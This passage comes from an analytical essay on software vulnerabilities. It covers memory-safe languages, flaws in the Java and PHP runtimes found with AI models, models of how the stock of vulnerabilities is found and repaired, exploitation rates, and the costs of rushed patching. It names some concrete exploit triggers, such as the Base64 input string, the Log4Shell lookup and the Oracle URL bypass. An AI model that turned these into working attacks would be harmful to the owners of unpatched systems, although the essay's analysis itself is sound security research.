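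These rules treat a fault that would appear once in a trillion uses the same as one that would appear every day. They cover code that no test has run, and nobody needs to guess what an attacker will try. For this kind of error, the model's probabilities for the user, *q*, and the attacker, *a*, become irrelevant.

If OpenSSL's programmers had written the heartbeat code in Rust in the obvious way, a false length would have made the copy fail instead of sending out private memory. An attacker might still have crashed that part of the server, because the check protects secrets by stopping the program. The check also only prevents reads from crossing the boundary between pieces of memory. If the programmers had reused one large buffer for successive clients, a false length could still have returned an earlier client's data, since the read would have stayed inside the buffer.

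Defences that make memory errors harder to exploit are less durable, because the error is still in the code and an attacker can look for another way to use it. PHP, the language used by a large share of the world's websites, has hardened the part of its interpreter that allocates memory. Yu and Qian found that the new measures stop current exploits but fall short against determined attackers who adapt, and they describe new techniques that still work.

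Anderson's estimate that a better compiler would only double Paddy's search time treats all critical bugs alike. But Google says memory errors tend to be more severe than other vulnerabilities, easier to reach remotely and more likely to attract attackers. Removing them should therefore help more than their share of critical bugs alone suggests, though it still gives a weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof that the program does what it should.

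### The unsafe code underneath

Software that controls hardware has to work with raw memory addresses. Rust therefore lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", where they can perform a few operations that the compiler can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

Android had a near miss with CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images, which could write past the end of a buffer. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with memory that programs can't access, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting memory. Vander Stoep says this made the flaw impossible to exploit. The crash reports didn't make clear that an overflow had caused the crashes, which slowed the engineers down.

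Unsafe blocks make up 4% of Android's five million lines of Rust, or 200,000 lines. At C's rate of 1,000 memory errors per million lines, they would contain about 200 errors. Google had found one in all of Android's Rust code. Vander Stoep isn't sure why, but mentions that most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks and that reviewers look at these blocks more closely. Programmers also tend to keep them small and wrap them in safe code, so a reviewer can check each one separately.

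An attacker can concentrate on the same blocks. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Cloud companies use such monitors to run many customers' systems on one physical computer and keep them apart. The error, in an unsafe operation, let a malicious customer's system write out of bounds into the monitor's memory. An attacker could easily crash the host this way, but the model failed to turn the flaw into a full exploit. Anthropic did not name the software because no patch existed yet, so outsiders could verify little of the report.

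Java code can't normally write out of bounds, but the runtime it runs on includes some machine code hand-tuned for speed. The Java flaw of November 2026 was in one such routine, which decodes Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with letters, digits and a few symbols. The routine handles 64 characters at a time on certain recent Intel and AMD processors. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that if the input ended in a short, malformed piece, the routine calculated a negative output length and wrote 64 bytes where it should have written at most two. Java then correctly reported that the input was invalid, but the routine had already overwritten up to 62 bytes of neighbouring memory.

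A string of 64 letter A's followed by one equals sign was enough to trigger a flaw in OpenJDK's Base64 decoder, according to Calif, the security firm that found it (quoted in Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw*, 2026). Software that encodes Base64 correctly never produces that string, because the equals sign only fills up an incomplete group of four characters and 64 is a multiple of four. A developer who tested the string once could still have missed the flaw, because the runtime uses a safe version of the decoder until it has done about 10,000 decodes, and only then switches to the fast routine that contains the flaw.

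The attacker couldn't choose the bytes that the routine wrote, only when and where it wrote them. Calif used those bytes to overwrite the stored length of a nearby array. Java still checked each access against that length, but the length was now wrong, so the attacker could write chosen values past the end of the array and eventually read memory. The researchers then ran their own code on default installations of several widely used server products, without logging in. Other firms found it easy to crash an affected server but difficult to take one over. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* says that nobody had reported an attack by 18 November, the day after the fix. Volz and Freedman's *AI helps find major security bug in Java* says that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model to find the bug.

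PHP is similar, but far more of its underlying code is unsafe. People who write websites in PHP never handle memory addresses, but the interpreter that runs their code is a C program. In October 2026, the interpreter's developers fixed two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

The first flaw appears when PHP runs out of memory and jumps straight to its clean-up code. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains that if PHP was halfway through building a data structure, the clean-up code treats the structure as complete and acts on leftover bytes. The second flaw is a use after free. When an error interrupts a request, PHP can free some memory but keep a reference to it, and the next request that the same process handles may follow that reference. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* points out that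 attacks contain no string for a filter to look for, because the attacker only has to make a request fail at exactly the wrong moment. In ordinary use, running out of memory only makes the request fail, and the visitor tries again.

Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security firm Wiz, who say that the flaws had been there for decades and that AI models greatly lowered the effort needed to show that an attack was possible. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, a developer came across signs of the first flaw in 2024, while dealing with the results of a security audit. Nobody knew of a way to exploit it, and the proposed repairs might have broken existing software, so the team worked on clearer problems first. On 11 August 2026 Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause on the same day.

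The PHP team's choice in 2024 follows Hoare's reasoning about rare errors almost exactly, and it held only until somebody looked for an attack. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that intruders have since used the flaws to run code on a researcher's decoy server. In May, Ryan A. (2026) described another old PHP error of this kind in *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*. It was a use after free in the function that rebuilds stored data, which had been vulnerable since version 5.1.

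The errors were in machine code and C, so neither case counts against memory-safe languages as such. But a program written in a safe language is only as safe as the runtime beneath it, and one error there can expose every program that runs on it. Scanners that look for outdated libraries also miss such errors. As Hackaday notes, fixing the Java error means replacing the runtime everywhere it is installed.

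### Flaws with no memory error at all

Log4Shell, one of the most serious vulnerabilities of its decade, became public in December 2021 and involved only valid memory accesses. The vulnerability was in Log4j, a Java library that records what a program does, including details such as the usernames entered in failed logins. If the text being recorded contained a specially marked expression, Log4j replaced the expression with a value it looked up. One kind of expression made Log4j fetch a Java object from a network address.

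An attacker could therefore type such an expression, containing the address of their own computer, into a login form. When the program recorded the failed login, Log4j contacted that computer and, on many systems, loaded and ran the code it received. The feature had been in Log4j since 2013 and worked as designed, and honest users had no reason to enter such an expression as their name. The developers first restricted the feature, found that this was not enough, and then removed lookups in messages.

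Even the emergency measures created a new vulnerability. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2022) describes an Amazon tool that searched customers' systems for running Java programs and patched them automatically. The tool ran each customer's copy of Java with full privileges on the host computer, so a malicious customer could replace that copy with another program and take over the host.

Rewriting old code in a safer language can also introduce logic flaws. In 2020 Java's developers moved the code that checks a common type of digital signature from C++ to Java. iTnews' *Java 15 introduced a cryptographic vulnerability* reports that the new version no longer checked that two numbers in the signature were nonzero. When both are zero, the equation used to check the signature always balances, so Java accepted a blank signature from anyone as genuine. The flaw lasted until April 2022. Standard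 test sets for such code consist of correct signatures, which the new version handled properly. Hackaday notes that Wycheproof, a public collection of deliberately invalid cases, already included this case.

Good design can also eliminate some classes of logic flaw. Google says it did this for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, by giving its programmers tools that keep text and code apart. Log4Shell was a related mistake, which is impossible in a logging library that never interprets the text it records. Other flaws depend on what the owner intended. In 2025 attackers were exploiting Oracle Identity Manager, a product that controls who may log in to a company's systems. The Hacker News' *CISA Warns of Actively Exploited Critical Oracle Identity Manager Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2025) explains that adding a few characters to the address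 of a protected page made the server treat it as public. A compiler could not have detected this flaw, because the programming language doesn't specify which pages the owner meant to protect.

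## Whether the supply of vulnerabilities runs out

Safe languages keep programmers from adding certain faults, but most of the code people rely on already exists, and its maintainers repair vulnerabilities one at a time. How much each repair helps depends on how many vulnerabilities remain. Fixing one vulnerability makes an attacker's job noticeably harder if the program has twenty, but if it has twenty thousand, the attacker can just find another.

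### A stock that nobody can count

Let *V* be the number of vulnerabilities in a program. Suppose that defenders find a share *h* of them each year and that maintainers repair everything the defenders find. Meanwhile programmers make *C* changes a year, and each change adds *b* new vulnerabilities on average. In one year, *V* changes by

*C* × *b* − *h* × *V*.

A hypothetical program starts with 5,000 vulnerabilities. Programmers make 10,000 changes a year (*C*), one in a hundred of which adds a vulnerability (*b*), and defenders find and fix 10% of the vulnerabilities each year (*h*). In the first year, the program loses 500 vulnerabilities and gains 100. After ten years, about 2,400 remain. The number levels off at *C* × *b* / *h* = 1,000, because defenders then fix 100 a year and programmers add 100.

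Suppose an attacker has one chance in a thousand of finding any particular vulnerability within a year. The attacker finds about five a year at the start and still finds one a year after the number of vulnerabilities has levelled off. To limit the attacker to one per decade, that number would have to fall to 100. This would happen if defenders found every vulnerability within a year, or if programmers introduced ten new ones a year instead of 100.

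Repair can also be the bottleneck. If software gains 100 new vulnerabilities a year and maintainers can repair only 80, the stock of vulnerabilities grows by 20 a year, no matter how many of them people report.

Nobody can observe *V* directly. Outsiders see only the number of discoveries, *h* × *V*, and the same number may come from finding most of a small stock of vulnerabilities or a small share of a large one. Researchers have been trying to tell these two cases apart for more than twenty years.

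### Four operating systems with no clear decline

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla looked for evidence that finding and fixing vulnerabilities was using up the supply. He studied 1,391 vulnerabilities that remained after he cleaned the data from ICAT, a US government index. Each release of a program ships with a fixed set of vulnerabilities. If patches remove some and add none, discoveries should become rarer as the release ages.

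He fitted trend lines to the vulnerability discoveries in Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a statistically significant decline. He then grouped the vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and discoveries clearly declined with age only in the 1999 group.

All the vulnerabilities together did show a decline, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. Rescorla thought this figure overstated the decline, because a program released in 2000 can't have a five-year-old flaw in 2002.

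The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) concluded from Rescorla's results that the supply of security bugs was "practically inexhaustible". Its own rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines, which means thousands in a large product. But Rescorla claimed only that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery. His samples were so small that he could have missed a real decline. For FreeBSD, the best-fitting curve shows the rate halving about every two years, but the uncertainty is almost as large as the estimate.

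In *RE*, a short reply on the Bugtraq mailing list, Whelan (2004) compares the argument to giving up on bailing out a leaking ship because the water level hasn't dropped. The comparison suits software as a whole, since new code keeps adding vulnerabilities. It works less well against the tests of single releases, because a release already on sale gets patches but little new code.

Changes in search effort are harder to rule out. If twice as many people search, the number of discoveries can stay level while the stock of vulnerabilities halves. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of discoveries, which was also what he was trying to explain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, later found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's code changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This could be because more workers produced more fixes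 or because more flaws drew in more workers.

### OpenBSD over twenty-two years

ICAT often listed only the recent versions that a flaw affected, so many flaws looked newer than they were. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) avoided this problem by tracing each OpenBSD flaw through the history of the source code. People reported 140 flaws between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of them were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, too large a drop to be explained by chance.

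The decline was slow, since people took more than two and a half years to report half of the original flaws they would find by 2005. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had estimated a faster decline from less data a year earlier, but he later told readers to use the new figures instead. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers cared more than most about security, so a decline there doesn't show that ordinary software improves too. They also couldn't measure how much effort people put into looking for flaws.

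Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by 2005, which would leave about 42. This estimate is hard to interpret because the model behind it puts no upper limit on the total number of discoveries. They used Musa's logarithmic model, the only one of the seven they tried that fitted acceptably. In that model, as in the *k*/*t* law, the rate of discovery eventually falls in inverse proportion to time. If their fitted curve continued, the rate would take about another 14 years to halve again, and in that time people would find about as many original flaws as they had in the first seven and a half years.

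Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, with 263 flaws, and added 1,630 from Firefox since 2011. In both programs, known flaws per line of code fell over the years, but newly written code did not get steadily better.

Part of that fall comes from the method, because Shi and colleagues counted a flaw only if somebody had found it by 2020. People had 22 years to search the first OpenBSD release but only months to search the last. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the true figures for recent releases may be higher. The 271 fixes that followed one model's search of Firefox in 2026 suggest the undercount can be large, though some of those flaws may be newer than the study.

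### Flaws that are getting older

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, examined 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects. To estimate when each one was introduced, they took a weighted average of the dates when programmers had last edited the lines changed by the fix and some neighbouring lines. They tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins were known. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the average was only 117 days too high.

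The average lifetime was 4.1 years, but it varied by project, from 2.1 years in Chromium to 8.7 in the network tool tcpdump. The average age at repair rose by about 43 days a year. Maintainers may have fixed most of the young flaws and moved on to the old ones, which would be good news. Or programmers may be adding flaws as fast as ever while the code around them ages.

Alexopoulos and colleagues reasoned that the distribution of ages would gradually change shape if maintainers were catching up. It stretched but stayed exponential, so they think the pessimistic explanation is more likely. The kernel developer Kees Cook had reported something similar for Linux in codeblog (2016). Flaws from 2011 to 2016 had lasted about five years, roughly as long as in a 2010 analysis. He wrote that developers were getting better at fixing bugs but were also adding more.

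Alexopoulos and colleagues did find one hopeful sign, which is that the flaws people fix are younger on average than the code as a whole, and in some projects, such as Chromium, the gap has widened. They inferred that parts of the old code may have matured, so that people no longer find flaws there. This assumes that people search the oldest code about as hard as other old code, which the researchers believed but had not measured.

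### When two people find the same flaw

Even if the number of vulnerabilities is shrinking, a repair stops an attacker who already knows of one only if it fixes that particular one. Brian, the well-funded defender in Anderson's example, had this problem with the bug found by Paddy, the attacker. Defenders are more likely to fix the attacker's bug if both sides tend to find the same flaws.

Rescorla's case against bug-hunting depends on this overlap. On a mailing list, Rescorla (2004) wrote that if an honest researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect break-ins unless an attacker finds it again or somebody else discloses it. Publishing it with a repair does harm, because attackers learn of the flaw and many owners are slow to install the repair. Call that harm *C*_pub. Let *C*_priv be the extra harm if attackers find the flaw first and use it secretly, and *p* the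 probability that they ever do find it. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (*C*_priv + *C*_pub) > *C*_pub.

If secret attacks would do as much harm as public ones, *p* has to be above 50%. If they would do nine times as much, it only has to be above 10%. Rescorla thought secret attacks usually did less harm, because news of them soon leaked. He also reasoned that if the stock of vulnerabilities was so large that years of repair hardly reduced it, *p* must be tiny. He concluded that routinely publishing ordinary flaws might not be worthwhile, although research into new kinds of flaw still could be.

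His estimate of *p* assumes that every flaw is equally likely to be found next. But discoveries of the same flaw often coincide, as they did with Heartbleed, PHP2Shell and the duplicate reports to curl. According to the news site Linux Stans, Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, complained in May 2026 that duplicate AI reports had made the kernel's private security list almost unmanageable.

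OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel in October 2026 gives a rough idea of how much its findings overlapped with other people's public work. By the company's own count, the scan reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and produced working exploits for 948 distinct bugs. When it finished ten days later, 61 already had repairs in the main code, 43 had repairs waiting, and people were reporting and publicly discussing another 299. If other people had found all 403 independently, the overlap would be 23% if the 403 are among the 1,724 vulnerabilities, or 43% if they are among the 948 bugs. The real overlap was probably lower, because some of the 403 may have come from OpenAI's own reports.

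A large overlap weakens Rescorla's argument for keeping quiet, because an attacker may soon find whatever an honest researcher has just found.

Overlap between different teams' findings can also help estimate the total number of vulnerabilities. If one team finds 100 flaws and a second finds 50, including five that the first also found, the first team has apparently found about a tenth of what there is to find, so the total is about 1,000. If the teams work in similar ways, they will find more of the same flaws and the estimate will be too low.

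### A hundred thousand CVEs

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for the year by 13 November 2026. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to AI search but credits only 442 entries, less than half a percent, to Anthropic's programme. Clubic (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update, a record at the time, and more than a thousand in November's.

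These totals depend on how flaws are catalogued as well as how many there are. Shi and colleagues found that 136 of their 263 OpenBSD entries had no CVE number, and that 141 Firefox CVE numbers each covered three or more flaws. The figure of 442 is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws Anthropic's models have found, especially since the company had disclosed only a small part of its findings in April.

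Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that VulnCheck and GitHub had been adding old flaws to the catalogue, which inflated the total. The amount of software was also growing. Dips in the count often happen because the people who process the entries are ill or on holiday. The article's forecast of about 66,000 for the year came from FIRST, an association of security response teams. The actual count exceeded that forecast by half with seven weeks of the year left.

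The number of reported vulnerabilities can rise even as software becomes more secure. After Heartbleed, the rate of changes to OpenSSL tripled, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The library had fewer CVE entries in earlier years, when hardly anybody was looking for vulnerabilities, so comparing CVE counts would wrongly suggest that it was safer then.

A sudden rise in discoveries can also happen whether the stock of vulnerabilities is small or enormous. The table follows two invented programs that each gain 100 vulnerabilities a year. Defenders found 100 a year in each until a new tool doubled the share they found.

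| Vulnerabilities found | Program with 1,000 at the start | Program with 1,000,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the new tool | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Year 2 | 180 | 200 |
| Year 3 | 164 | 200 |
| Year 5 | 141 | 200 |
| Year 10 | 113 | 200 |

Nobody could tell the two programs apart in year 1, and 2026 is roughly year 1 of widespread AI search. Data from later years will help show whether the supply is running out only if the tools stop improving for long enough, since a better tool would raise the count of vulnerabilities found again.

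### "The defects are finite"

Mozilla is optimistic that the supply will run out. It writes of Firefox that "the defects are finite" and that developers are entering a world where they can find them all. Any program's defects are finite, as Hoare's half million errors were, but whether developers can find them all depends on how Firefox is built. Its developers designed it in modules so that people could reason about it, so Mozilla expects it to contain no flaws beyond an expert's understanding. If models can find whatever an expert can, they should eventually find all the defects.

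Mozilla mentions a risk to this argument in a footnote. As AI does more of the programming, code may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws may become harder to find at least as fast as search tools improve. The argument also rests on the bugs Mozilla has seen, which would not include a flaw that neither researchers nor models could recognise.

Repeated searches of the same code have so far continued to find flaws. The second model used to search Firefox led to far more fixes than the first. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a similar, earlier pattern when people used fuzzers on the Linux drivers for USB devices. A researcher reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017, then resumed the work in 2019 and reported another batch. Another team built a fuzzer that imitates USB devices and found still more vulnerabilities in kernel versions that had already been fuzzed extensively.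 In Linux as a whole, Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no drop in the average lifetime of memory-related flaws after modern fuzzers arrived.

As with SQLite's fuzzers, each method may have had little left to find while the next one found more. To separate the two effects, a project would have to rerun the same model after the repairs, then run its successor on the same version of the code. If the old model found almost nothing and the new one found hundreds, the supply would be running out only for people who had only the old model.

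Maintainers may be getting ahead of bug reports in one part of Linux, BPF, the subsystem that lets users run small programs inside the kernel after it checks that they are safe. When Torvalds released a test version of Linux 7.4 on 8 November 2026, he passed on a claim by Alexei Starovoitov, who helps to maintain BPF, that fixes there now arrive faster than new bug reports. Torvalds gave no counts, and Linuxiac quotes him as saying that most other areas "haven't reached that point yet".

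If the claim is right, the backlog of reported bugs is shrinking, but the number of unreported bugs remains unknown. Linux Stans adds that reports can also fall because people stop sending them or because maintainers get better at discarding useless ones. BPF also had a head start, because a developer had been using AI for some time to review changes before they entered the code. In the model, that lowers *b*, the number of new vulnerabilities per change, which permanently reduces the level at which the stock settles. Across the kernel as a whole, however, *C* is growing. Linux 7.4 took in 19,671 changes in its first two weeks, compared with 16,267 for the previous version, although many of the changes were fixes.

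### Old flaws in code that was supposed to be safer

AI searches have found flaws up to 27 years old. Google's Android figures suggest that old code has several times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, but there is so much old code that it could still contain many. In 2005, for example, at least 61% of OpenBSD's lines had not changed since 1998.

The density figures count only known flaws, though, and the repairs in Linux 7.4 suggest that people had searched some old code less than the rest. According to Linux Stans, neglected parts of the kernel got a steady stream of repairs, and a little-used file system called 9p got dozens. Perhaps people rarely searched these parts until automated tools made it easier. The public record is too incomplete to show whether this is true, because kernel developers stopped labelling AI-assisted changes in October, and few had used the label before.

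The famous old flaws are also a biased sample, since a 27-year-old flaw is more likely to make news than a two-year-old one. A fair comparison with the Android figures would need the ages of all the flaws a model finds. If most are recent, Google is right that developers should concentrate on new code. If many are old, old code looked safer than it was because earlier searches were too weak, and attackers can now run better searches.

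## How often vulnerabilities are exploited and what rapid patching costs

Most people use software with many unrepaired vulnerabilities but don't experience a break-in in a given year. An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit that works on other people's machines, reach those machines, and then use that access to get money or information or cause disruption. Few people can do all of that, and most who can want something in return.

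Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made a similar argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). A criminal who attacks strangers can't tell beforehand who has both a weak defence and a full bank account, so the attack has to be profitable on average. In an invented example, an exploit costs $100,000 to develop and each break-in brings in $50. The attacker needs 2,000 victims to break even, so a program with few users isn't worth attacking. If the exploit costs only $1,000, 20 victims are enough. A vulnerability can therefore stay harmless for years simply because exploiting it would lose money.

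### About one in seventy

VulnCheck keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Clubic reports that VulnCheck puts the share of CVE entries that have been exploited at about 1.4% and calls it stable.

The number of exploited flaws can rise even when the share of published flaws that are exploited does not. VulnCheck identified 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). By mid-November 2026 it had added 1,363 for the year, 54% more than in all of 2025. CVE entries had more than doubled, so by these counts the share fell from 1.8% to 1.4%.

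These percentages are rough. The additions can include flaws from earlier years, although The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) presents all 1,363 as part of this year's 100,000. Attackers have also had little time to use the newest flaws, and many of the new entries describe flaws that the software's maker found and fixed. For example, Google had found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in a July update of Chrome (Business Standard, 2026).

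The same article, from late July, says the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue showed no rise in 2026. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, compiles the catalogue to tell federal agencies what to fix. CISA includes a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks, and a clear remedy, such as a patch. VulnCheck's list includes many more flaws. In the first half of 2026, a third of the flaws added to it were in content management systems, the software behind many websites.

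Timing may explain more of the difference than the rules do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports nearly 500 VulnCheck additions in the first half of the year, only about 13% more than half of the 2025 total. By July, neither catalogue had shown a large increase. If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, its daily rate of additions more than doubled after June.

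VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. One of the 14 came from Anthropic's programme, which had reported more than 23,000 findings but had led to only 126 published CVE entries. Attackers would have had to find the unpublished flaws independently.

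### Hours, days or months

VulnCheck, Recorded Future and Rapid7 have published figures for how soon attacks follow disclosure. VulnCheck's come from its catalogue. Business Standard quotes the figures Recorded Future gave to the press. Rapid7's come from Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

| Company | What it measures | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
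| VulnCheck | Median time from a flaw's CVE entry to its listing as exploited | 120 days | 80 days (first half) |
| VulnCheck | Share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of the CVE entry | about 29% | about 23% (first half) |
| Recorded Future | Average time attackers took to exploit a flaw, with no starting point given | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Rapid7 | Share of exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure | — | 71% (third quarter) |

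These figures can't all describe the same set of flaws. In the first half of 2026, attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of their CVE entries, about 40% of VulnCheck's additions. That is hard to reconcile with 71% within a week, unless attackers sped up enormously over the summer or Rapid7 leaves out most old flaws. VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers first used years after disclosure, which lengthens its median.

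VulnCheck's own figures don't clearly show that attackers are getting faster. The median delay fell by a third, but the share attacked on or before the day of the CVE entry also fell, and the number attacked within a month stayed steady. A CVE entry can also appear after a public warning, so some attacks that seem to come before disclosure actually follow it.

Some attacks start soon after a flaw is published. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a controller for supermarket refrigerators, and one of them lets a stranger take full control with a single request and no password. According to Clubic, somebody tried to exploit one of the flaws on a VulnCheck decoy machine an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US government's vulnerability database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches in March, so owners could only take the device off the internet or replace it.

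A published exploit may not work, though. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% above that of 2025. Their most common reason for rejecting an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit code.

### Several flaws for one break-in

On a well-defended system, an attacker needs more than one flaw. Chrome's sandbox, for example, keeps web pages in separate processes that can't freely open the user's files or start other programs. An attacker who takes over such a process usually needs another flaw, in the browser or the operating system, to get out of it. The attacker may also need a flaw that lets them read memory, because code addresses are unpredictable.

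Suppose an attack needs three different kinds of flaw, and at any given time the attacker has a 50% chance of having a working flaw of each kind. If these chances are independent, the attacker has all three only one eighth of the time. Repairing any one of the three flaws also stops the attack. Paddy, the attacker in Anderson's example, needed only one bug out of a million, but he would need one for every barrier to attack a sandboxed program.

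In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that attackers had been taking over its employees' iPhones by chaining together four zero-days. The attack began with a message attachment that the victim never had to open.

Exploit prices offer some evidence that these barriers have made attacks more expensive. Zerodium, which bought exploits and resold them to governments, advertised up to $1.5 million in 2016 for a chain that could take over an iPhone remotely, and raised the top price to $2 million in 2019. Crowdfense, another buyer, advertised $5 million to $7 million in 2024.

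These prices are advertised maximums from different companies, and few actual sales are public. Prices also rise when governments want more exploits, even if finding them is no harder. Supply matters too, and in 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because researchers were offering it so many. The price lists are still good evidence that taking over a current phone costs far more than an ordinary criminal can recover from ordinary victims. They don't apply to the refrigerator controller, which an attacker could take over with one request.

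### Herley's case against worst-case advice

Herley has also argued that security experts ignore what their advice costs. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he considered the advice to check web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. He valued an hour of every American internet user's time at $2.6 billion. If each user spent a minute a day checking addresses, that would add up to about six hours a year, worth nearly $16 billion. Herley put direct losses from phishing at about $60 million a year, so the checks would cost over 250 times as much as those losses. He concluded that users who ignore such advice are acting rationally.

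*Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why bad security advice persists. To refute the claim that a system needs a certain safeguard to be secure, somebody would have to find a system that is secure without it. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, because one that has survived so far may still be breached later. No observation can therefore justify removing a safeguard, although new attacks can justify adding more.

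This is right about claims that something is necessary for security in general, but researchers can still test narrower claims. Many organisations used to make employees change their passwords every few months, supposedly to lock out anyone who had stolen an old one. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina tested this on real password histories. Given an old password, they could work out the new one within seconds for about 41% of accounts. Such evidence helped lead the US standards agency NIST to advise against routine password changes in 2017.

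Herley's cost comparison also depends on losses in a typical year, and a rare attack can cause far greater losses. In June 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread through company networks around the world, partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. A patch can also protect millions of people while taking little of their attention, whereas checking web addresses takes everyone's time every day.

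The comparison is still useful for deciding what to patch first. If attackers use only one flaw in seventy, treating every flaw as an emergency wastes most of the effort. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found. In June CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers were already using and machines reachable from the internet. But an organisation that waits for evidence of attacks will sometimes be among the first victims.

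### Fixes that break things

Patches can also make software less dependable. Linus Torvalds complained in 2026 that developers were sending him minor fixes, many of them prompted by AI tools, late in a Linux release cycle. Even a trivial fix can cause a new problem. In Torvalds's words, "low chance is still not zero chance" (Kundu, *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*). He objected to the timing of fixes for old, unimportant bugs and wanted developers to look for newly introduced faults at that stage.

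Even if each fix is unlikely to cause a serious disruption, releasing more fixes makes at least one disruption more likely. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the security firm Qualys reported in The Business Times. If each fix had a hypothetical 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious disruption somewhere, the chance of at least one would be 6% with 60 fixes and 70% with 1,200. Most customers install only some of these fixes, so each customer's risk is lower.

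The most damaging known case involved a security product, CrowdStrike's Falcon, which monitors computers for intruders from inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers a small data file with new rules for recognising attacks. One rule checked a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program had never read it. This time it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

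Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they started, so people had to repair them by hand. The company normally released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent these data files to everyone at once to respond quickly to new attacks.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made a similar mistake on 5 December 2025. Its engineers changed a security tool across the whole network at once to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building web pages. The change set off a failure that affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Attackers could use the React flaw to run their own code on customers' servers, so acting quickly was reasonable, but the engineers could have tried the change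 on a small part of the network first. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare promises to release such changes gradually, as it already did with new software.

### Six days in November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email service failed for nearly a day. Over the next six days, outages also hit the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, as well as JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the National Security Agency and others. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Senator Mark Warner said the likely cause was organisations rushing to fix vulnerabilities. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, said she suspected that this also caused the National Security Agency's outage.

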